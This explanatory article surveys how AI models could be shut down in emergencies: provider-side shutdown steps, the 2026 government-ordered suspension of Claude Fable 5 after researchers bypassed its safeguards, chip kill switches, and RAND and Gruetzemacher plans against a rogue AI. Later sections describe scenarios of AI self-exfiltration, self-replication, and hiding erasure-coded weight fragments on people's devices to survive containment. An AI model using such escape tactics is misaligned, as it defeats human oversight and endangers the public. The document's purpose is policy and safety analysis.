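A deliberate power cut could be larger than either event. If the frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, cutting 10,000 megawatts at once would raise it by roughly a quarter to a third of a hertz, though this is a crude estimate because the response depends on which power stations are running. Local voltage may become a problem sooner, since the data centres are close together. Those in Loudoun County, Virginia, can together draw over 4,200 megawatts.

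Large AI sites therefore have to shut down in stages, while the grid operator reduces generation at the same pace. A reduction of 3,800 megawatts spread over half an hour is about 127 megawatts a minute. Stopping the programs but leaving the power on does not avoid the problem, because idle computers use less electricity, as the drop at Facebook's data centres showed. Staff could cut a site's outside network connections before gradually reducing its power, so that the software has less chance to spread during the shutdown. Reconnection also needs limits, and NERC recommends that agreements with large customers specify how fast they may return.

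In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a similar review of cryptocurrency mines, which also drop off the grid during brief faults. NERC has also moved from advice towards rules. Wharton reports that NERC must submit its first standards for large computing sites to the federal energy regulator by 31 December 2026. Under the draft rules, owners and operators of sites of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection would have to register. The first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need. Requirements to stay connected through short dips in voltage should follow in 2027. These would prevent many accidental disconnections, but a planned shutdown would still need an agreed rate for reducing power demand.

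### The remedies and their costs

Some of these weaknesses are cheap to fix. Rogers gave its emergency staff SIM cards from other carriers and bought backup connections for its operations centre. It also built a separate management network, which costs more because it needs its own routers and lines.

Separating the mobile core from the fixed one was a much bigger project. Rogers at first told a parliamentary committee that it would cost at least C$250 million (*Responses to new RFIs*, 2022), and Xona Partners give a later figure of C$261 million. Xona don't regard the shared core as a design flaw, since many large operators have one. With two cores, a fault like the one in 2022 should take down only half of the services, but Rogers has twice as many cores to maintain.

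Out-of-band access also gives intruders a second way in, possibly to every important router. It needs strong protection, but if that protection relies on the main network for logins or DNS, it will fail when that network does.

CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small group of machines first, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed in 2024, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But sending files in stages also means most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

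An emergency stop order sent in stages could fail because the software it targets may spread before the order reaches every machine. But a faulty order sent to every machine at once could do as much damage as CrowdStrike's file. Developers can reduce this conflict between speed and safety by testing the stop mechanism in stages beforehand, so that the emergency order is only a short command to software that has already proved reliable.

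Independent control systems help only if they don't interfere with each other. AWS ran three copies of its DNS program so that the failure of one would not matter, but a conflict between two of them caused the outage. Afterwards, AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to limit how much capacity the automatic safety check can remove, and to test recovery from a mass loss of leases.

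Facebook's drills made its restart easier, though a drill that takes real services offline can itself cause an outage. Rogers had also held drills before 2022, but they had not revealed that staff would lose their phones and the operations centre would lose its connection. After the outage, Rogers ran more exercises in which staff talked through hypothetical failures, and Xona Partners recommended going beyond such discussions. A more demanding exercise that need not disturb customers would be to take away the responders' company phones and normal logins for a few hours and see whether they can still reach the equipment.

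## From 2023: stopping a model at its provider, its chips or its data centre

Most large commercial AI models run in clouds like the one that failed in Virginia in October 2025. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic loads copies of a model's weights onto servers in many data centres. Customers' software sends requests to an endpoint, which passes each one to a copy of the model. Customers never receive the weights, so if the provider stops answering requests, they lose access to the model.

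The provider doesn't run all of these servers itself, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull". Anthropic offers its Claude models on its own platform and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Other companies resell access or build the model into their own products, some of them through one of those clouds. Anyone can download the weights of some other models and run them on a private server, a laptop or a phone, without any contact with the developer.

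### A provider's shutdown, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent's program runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, and after each step it queries the model for its next action. At 10:00 the agent instructs the company's bank to pay €20,000 to the wrong account. At 10:02 it starts a job on another firm's mailing service, which begins e-mailing false bank details to thousands of suppliers. At 10:05 the model's provider notices and starts a shutdown.

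| Step | What it stops | What it fails to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Block the endpoint | New requests, so the agent can't get its next instruction from this model | The payment order and the mailing job. The agent's program also keeps running and may switch to another provider's model |
| Revoke keys | Access with keys that the provider issued, including through any address it forgot to block | The agent's access to the bank and the mailing service, which issued their own keys |
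| End running jobs | Answers that the model is still producing, and requests waiting in a queue | The mailing job, which runs on another firm's computers |
| Stop the virtual machine | The agent's program | The payment order and the mailing job. If the customer rents the machine elsewhere, the provider can't take this step at all |
| Lock the weights | Loading the model onto more servers, and copying the file from the provider's storage | Copies that have already left |

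After all five steps the model is off, but the suppliers are still receiving e-mails. The customer will probably have to call the bank and the mailing service, because neither firm deals with the model's provider. The bank may be able to cancel a payment waiting for the next batch, but an instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds.

This order suits an agent that has made a mistake. If staff fear someone is copying the weights, they should lock the weights first. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can move that in under seven minutes. If the provider limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, copying takes about 11 hours, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice it.

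### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw both.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called. The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat.

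After persuasion failed, the government used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the order arrived. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

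The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic also had to stop the model in other companies' clouds. It asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of AWS's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). That copy is timed 01:26 on 13 June. A copy of Anthropic's own notice, in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timed 00:50. Neither gives a time zone. If both times are in GMT, Anthropic's notice went out about three and a half hours after the order, and AWS's about four hours after it.

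The effects then passed down the chain of resellers. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* reports that this reseller switched the model off on both its routes, through Anthropic and through AWS. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice that the web-hosting company Netlify posted at 08:25 GMT, more than six hours after users lost access, saying that requests to Fable were failing. At GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, the chat assistant produced errors for everyone who selected Fable until staff removed the model from the service. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) adds that users had to choose another model by hand.

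The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. GitLab's experience suggests the fallback did not work everywhere. Customers may not have known everywhere they used Fable. In National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lawyers advised companies to check for other names for the model and automatic routing rules that might still lead to it.

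Users lost the newest model but kept all of Anthropic's others. Fable had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily. The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension, and outside cloud services were to follow. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often.

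It is doubtful that the danger justified the order. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the warning seriously. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another reported worry, unauthorised access from China, about which the government has published little.

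The case shows that a willing provider can withdraw a model from several clouds in an evening. It was an easy test in most respects. The model was not resisting and nobody had reported stolen weights, so Anthropic only had to refuse requests and could leave the weights where they were.

### Removing Claude from US agencies

Removal was slower in organisations that had used Claude for longer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to phase the products out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, so the order was not an emergency stop.

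Some agencies found it easy to stop using Claude. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had used it for programming, and a spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that they had moved to other products without difficulty. The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on several models, so staff could remove one and keep the service running. Neither account gives the time the change took.

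Removal was more complicated for the Defense Department, whose first deadline was 27 August. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* revealed a memo of 6 March that allowed 180 days, or until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a nearly identical memo of 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. On 5 October, 220 days after the original order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

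Officials and users disagree about what happened in between. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the transition was about 90% complete in early September, and that Maven, the department's main platform for intelligence data, had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But a BBC report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said that Claude was part of Maven and that the department was still using it for intelligence and military operations in the week before the announcement. Some parts of Maven may have moved before others, but nobody has explained the discrepancy.

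The 2026 removals don't show how long removal takes, because the 220 days include a court battle that ran until late September and any time staff kept using Claude because they still wanted it. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* dates the appeals court's ruling for the department to 25 September. Estimates from the spring vary widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the technical swap on a classified network at minutes and retraining users at much longer. Users quoted by Capacity (2026) expected that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months. A useful measurement would run from the order to the last request each system sent to Claude, and separately record how long staff needed to do the same work without it.

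### Weights that anyone can download

A provider cannot do any of this with a model that other people run themselves. In February 2023 Meta announced a model called LLaMA and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete them from the computers of people who had already saved them.

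Meta and many other developers have since published weights on purpose. Researchers can study these models closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. No provider can withdraw a downloaded copy, so an order like the one against Fable would not have affected a business that ran such a copy on its own servers.

Nobody can recall a model in an emergency once people have downloaded it. The program that runs it doesn't need the developer's permission, so there is no endpoint to block or key to revoke. The developer can delete the official download, websites can remove their copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These measures slow down new users but don't affect copies on private machines. A blocklist of known files will also miss a model that a user has retrained slightly, because retraining produces a different file.

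In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assess two possible technical remedies. One is a model that runs only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights are of little use elsewhere. The other is a model that people can't retrain for dangerous purposes. They give both their lowest grade for readiness, which is for ideas that lack even working prototypes. They give their highest grade to limits on releasing weights because these face no technical hurdle, but such limits work only before the weights are published.

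### What lawmakers meant by a shutdown

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but not copies outside the developer's control.

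The bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled because developers of open models had objected to earlier drafts. They feared having to shut down copies on strangers' computers, which nobody could do. The limit made the duty possible to meet, but it excluded the copies that are hardest to stop, and a developer who published its weights had less left to shut down. Other parts of the bill partly made up for this by requiring reasonable care against severe harm from modified versions too.

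SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. That would have given the state a second place to intervene if a developer refused. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous in the wrong setting. American lawmakers returned to the idea in 2026 with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

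Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provision on halting "in a safe state", takes a different approach. It requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. If a bank's staff stop their credit-scoring program, other banks that use the same model carry on. This is sensible when one bank has a fault, but it doesn't help if the model itself is dangerous. However, the duty doesn't depend on who controls the weights, so it also covers a recruitment program built on a downloaded model.

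### Chips that need permission to run

Chips offer another way to stop a model whose weights are out of reach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, makes the case for this approach, and HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes their view that AI computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chips are easier to control than a file of weights because a large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply a buyer, and inspectors can count the chips. Few companies design the most advanced chips, and Barnett and colleagues add that only dozens of factories make them.

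In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, suggested that advanced chips should run only with an operating licence that expires. A protected part of the chip would check the digitally signed licence, and the chip would stop working without a current one. A regulator could then stop a chip by not renewing its licence, without having to find the chip or send it anything.

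It is hard to choose how long a licence should last. If licences run for 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, half of the chips will still be working 15 days after the regulator stops renewing. Stopping every chip within an hour would require licences that last no more than an hour, but then any fault that blocked renewals for an hour would also stop every chip, including those that hospitals rely on. All the chips would then need new licences at once, the same problem that stalled AWS's recovery in 2025.

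A second proposal is to have chips confirm their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is less informative, because a nearby chip may just have a poor connection. A government can use location checks to find out which data centres it would have to shut down, but the checks do not stop anything by themselves.

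The third proposal is remote disabling, in which a regulator sends a signed command that makes the chip switch itself off. This can be faster than waiting for a licence to expire, but the command has to reach the chip, and an owner who wants to keep using the chip can disconnect it from the outside network first.

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, objects to all hidden or compulsory switches. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch built into a chip is itself a vulnerability, because attackers could find it and use it. He cited the Clipper chip, the US government's attempt in the 1990s to keep its access to encrypted telephone calls, which turned out to have security flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because Chinese officials had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it sold in China.

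One reply is that data centres already have this vulnerability to some degree. CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped millions of computers even though its software has no kill switch. Another is that the authority can be divided. For example, a chip could accept the command only if three of five separate bodies sign it. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one body's key, the chance of stealing at least three is about one in 100,000. This is also more dependable in an emergency than relying on one body. If each body is available 90% of the time, at least three are available 99% of the time. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently.

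Dividing the keys among five bodies doesn't help if the flaw is in the part of the chip that checks the signatures, because an attacker could then bypass all five at once. Designers often can't repair such a flaw after the chip leaves the factory. This is the strongest part of Nvidia's objection, and CNAS itself accepts that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against skilled attackers. A location check carries less risk, because an attacker who breaks it can give a false position but can't turn off a data centre.

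In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based location checks and usage controls their lowest grade for readiness. Chips already in use would also lack these controls. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Even if every new chip had the controls from the start, the older chips would still supply a tenth of that power after two years, far more than is needed to run an existing model.

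### How much depends on staying in data centres

Barnett and colleagues consider an emergency shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI runs only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are not sure anyone could stop it.

Data centre staff can stop programs, disconnect cables and finally cut the power, including the generators, though a large site has to do this in stages to protect the grid. But someone first has to know which data centre to shut down. A cloud company can see who rents its servers more easily than what they run on them. If it can't tell which customer is running the dangerous model, it may have to stop every customer's programs in the building.

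The condition also covers far more places than the giant sites in Virginia. The 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example fits on a single server with eight AI chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. Such a server can sit in a university basement and draws around 10 kilowatts, too little for a grid operator to notice. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes at four bits each and fits on a good gaming computer.

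As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's models probably met the condition in June 2026, when the company switched two of them off in an evening. A model with published weights fails it if even one person has saved a copy at home. A closed model can stop meeting it without warning, because a thief, or an agent with access to the file, needs to copy the weights only once.

Governments could act before an emergency to make the condition more likely to hold. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade for readiness to inspecting data centres and controlling what runs in them. They give a medium grade to moving AI chips into a few registered sites and to deciding which sites need watching, and their lowest grade to controls on personal computers.

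## 2025 to mid-2026: plans for an AI that has spread across the internet

In 2025 researchers began to write plans for an AI that has already left the data centres. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines what three of them would take: a worldwide internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, and software that hunts the AI down.

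He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or to the US government. He considers only options that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This leaves out cutting power to particular data centres, dividing networks into sections, and deterring or persuading the AI, although he thinks such measures are probably critical to any overall strategy. He also leaves out high-powered microwave weapons and strikes on power stations, because he doubts they could reach the whole world. His pessimism therefore applies only to the three options he considers, not to emergency shutdown in general.

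### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from coordinating. In 2011, Egypt's government took most of the country offline in about twenty minutes by giving orders to a handful of providers, but nobody has that authority over the whole internet.

The fastest method would use BGP. The largest carriers, called Tier 1 networks, own lines in many countries and reach the rest of the internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their route announcements at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also discard all routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, which happened by accident in a large outage in 2020. Other networks would then keep sending them traffic they couldn't deliver, instead of routing around them.

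The United States would struggle to do this alone. Most of these carriers are probably based elsewhere, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems might also mistake the withdrawals for a fault and reverse them automatically.

Another approach would use BGPsec, a more secure version of BGP. Networks that use BGPsec check digital certificates before they accept a route, and the certificate system depends on five regional registries. Revoking the large carriers' certificates would make those networks reject the carriers' routes. But in a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec. The survey was not representative, and the share among all networks was probably lower.

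DNS looks easier to control. At the top of the directory are 13 root servers, which tell other computers where to find the directories for endings such as .com. Twelve organisations run them on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

Vermeer estimates that if all the root servers stopped responding, saved answers would keep most names working for about a day. Some administrators also keep a copy of the whole root file. The shutdown would have to include every root server, because they all give the same answers and a computer that gets no reply from one can try another. An AI could also avoid DNS by saving numerical addresses beforehand.

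The remaining method is to disconnect the equipment. The world has more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, which carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful, since thousands of people would have to pull out cables at hundreds of sites.

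He estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. But satellites, connections within countries and private links would still work. Large content companies often connect directly to other networks over their own fibre, and some own undersea cables, so their traffic need not pass through a public exchange.

Vermeer doubts that losing BGP or DNS would stop a highly capable AI, which might set up its own routes through smaller networks under its control. Nobody has shown that an AI could do this on a large scale. It is much more certain that shutting down BGP or DNS would harm people, because payments, traffic control, public safety and industrial plants all depend on the internet.

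Even a perfect shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, and the people removing them would have to coordinate without the internet. Administrators had the same difficulty in 1988, when they couldn't receive the fixes for the Morris worm.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer focuses on the first, very brief part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy some small components.

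Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded by their construction, whereas long power lines are exposed. An attack might therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact while blacking out hospitals. The blackout would hurt the AI too, though data centres have generators.

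The number of weapons is another obstacle. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, get more than three-quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

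They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover between explosions.

The attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate unless the United States had convinced them beforehand of its real purpose. It also makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight the AI. If officials know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there with far less damage. Otherwise, the pulse has to cover enormous areas. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, though these problems seem to justify a stronger conclusion.

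### Software that hunts the AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, though they remain speculative. One kind, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines the AI uses and fill them with useless calculations. It would have to break into computers, adapt to each new environment and compete with the AI for processing time. Ideally, it would contain a kill switch so people could remove it afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it.

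The other kind is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would need enough independence to beat an opponent that adapts, yet people would have to keep it under control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter could have more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines.

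A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia's search for machines to fix also clogged networks. Blaster was fairly simple and could not adapt to attempts to remove it, so a capable AI would be a much harder target.

Vermeer suggests using the hunting tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the hunting tools travel over the same networks, so a shutdown would block them unless they were already in place or operators kept some links open for them.

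### How fast a large model could spread

The plans assume that a dangerous AI could copy itself around the world. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. The size of its weights is one such limit.

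A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Running it takes about eight large AI chips. With 141 gigabytes of memory each, eight chips hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the model's working data.

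If each copy made another every 2.2 hours and always found a suitable server, the number of copies would pass 1,000 after about 22 hours. This is much slower than Code Red, which doubled in minutes, and it leaves people some time to react. By then, the copies would also occupy about 8,000 large chips, which are expensive to run, so the chips' owners would have a good chance of noticing.

Network speed is less of a limit inside a data centre. At 100 gigabits a second, a copy takes 80 seconds, so the number of available chips matters more. An agent with stolen money or credentials might also rent chips like any other customer, which would attract less attention than a break-in.

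Smaller models weaken the limit further. The 15-gigabyte model takes two minutes to copy at 1 gigabit a second and runs on a gaming computer, which far more people own than a server with eight AI chips. Models of that size are less capable than the largest ones, but they are improving. An agent doesn't need its own weights if it can send requests to a provider's model. Its program may then be tiny and easy to copy, but the provider can cut off every copy it recognises.

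A one-terabyte model could in principle be split across 63 ordinary computers with 16 gigabytes of usable memory each. The model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and the data for each token would have to pass through all 63 computers in turn. At 50 milliseconds per step, one token would take about three seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than 50 minutes. If each computer is independently online 95% of the time, all 63 are online together only about 4% of the time, so the system would also need many spares.

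The hardware limit helps explain why a partial internet shutdown could still be useful. Vermeer writes that losing the fastest connections would seriously impede an AI's spread. If the remaining links ran at 1% of normal speed, copying the terabyte would take about nine days instead of 2.2 hours. But short messages between existing copies would still get through, so the shutdown would do less to stop the copies from coordinating.

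Even if enough hardware exists, a model may not be able to reach it. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models were getting much better at the separate skills they would need to copy themselves. The tests were simplified, so success in them does not show that a model could spread unnoticed across real networks.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials have to recognise what they are dealing with before anyone can use these plans. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different participants. Vermeer was one of the report's four authors.

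Across the four runs, 50 people played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

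The participants' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could ruin the right response later.

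Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. Lacking a better list of infrastructure to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad sectors, such as energy. Private companies make and run most of these systems, some of them abroad. Some participants said that stop switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an attacker might have taken over the software.

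In the second turn, participants wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks and that officials would need other ways to communicate. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up by both governments before a crisis. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because people might also wreck equipment needed for the response.

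Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents, but they had been told that the agents had already spread everywhere. Their view is therefore weak evidence of how likely such an attack is or how well real defences would work. The exercise is better evidence about decisions. Participants learned the attacker's identity after a week, and real investigators might need longer. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of even an outage that its own staff had started.

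### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) presents a framework in which the response also depends on the cause. It uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The framework then separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. Gruetzemacher was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper.

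An accident might involve many AI systems that react to each other too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. For these cases, he recommends circuit breakers that separate the systems and allow a quick restart, like the rules that halt stock trading during a steep fall. Against an adversary, he recommends that officials deliberately escalate to stronger measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Higher levels of government would have to authorise the more drastic measures.

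He also sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person has to approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
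| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm to people |

Gruetzemacher mostly advises against automatic triggers in Class 2, because a false alarm could endanger billions of people. He makes an exception for cases where people can no longer carry out the shutdown themselves.

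The best time to act against a capable AI adversary is just after it escapes, before it has built up copies elsewhere. He calls this period the self-exfiltration window. For the terabyte model, it might last hours over an ordinary connection and minutes inside a well-equipped data centre. Isolating one building might be enough then, but a few days later the same goal could require Class 1 measures.

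Circuit breakers work well for sudden accidents, but Gruetzemacher also counts slow dependence on AI as accidental loss of control. When people lose skills and oversight over many years, there is no obvious moment to trip a breaker. By the time somebody wanted to use it, the hospitals and power companies it was meant to protect might be unable to work without the AI.

He wants each breaker to disconnect its systems if the breaker itself is compromised. This guards against an attacker who disables the breaker, but it also lets an attacker who only wants disruption cause it easily by compromising the breaker. A similar rule helped take Facebook offline in 2021.

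A bigger weakness is that the framework leaves out detection and verification, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but the RAND participants couldn't even tell whether the attacker was a country. Responders who mistake an adversary for an accident may restart everything too early. The opposite mistake could keep networks off for weeks after a fault that staff could have fixed in an hour.

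### Why lifting containment can restore the danger

Gruetzemacher's main rule for adversarial incidents is to finish eradication, which he calls threat neutralisation, before lifting containment. If responders reconnect the networks while copies remain, the AI can spread again almost as if the shutdown had not happened. Infected computers in Egypt rejoined a botnet's scan soon after the country's routes came back. With a doubling time of seven hours, as in the worked example at the start, one surviving copy becomes 500 in about two and a half days.

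Gruetzemacher describes a case in which the AI prepares for the shutdown by splitting its weights among many people's phones and computers. A small program monitors the news for signs that the emergency is ending, then collects the pieces and restarts the model. He concedes that a model running across such devices might be extremely slow. But storing the pieces takes only disk space, and once the networks are back, the program could move them to a proper server.

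How many devices responders would have to clean depends on how the AI stored the pieces. Suppose it cut the terabyte into 1,000 pieces and saved each one on five devices. If responders clean a random half of the devices, each piece has a 97% chance of surviving, but the chance that all 1,000 survive is practically zero, and the model is useless if pieces are missing. Standard methods of protecting stored data could remove this weakness by encoding the model as 5,000 pieces, any 1,000 of which would be enough to rebuild it. Responders would then have to clean more than 80% of the devices, and most of the owners would not know that their devices held anything.

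He recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions until staff have checked them. He also proposes using Vermeer's hunting tools at this stage instead of during containment, because they do not quickly cut off the power, chips or networks that the AI needs. Using them later avoids some of the time pressure, but the tools would still need a way to reach machines that responders had disconnected.

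The surest method would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival. A hidden AI might give no sign of its presence, and the pressure to reconnect would grow with every day of lost trade and medical supplies.

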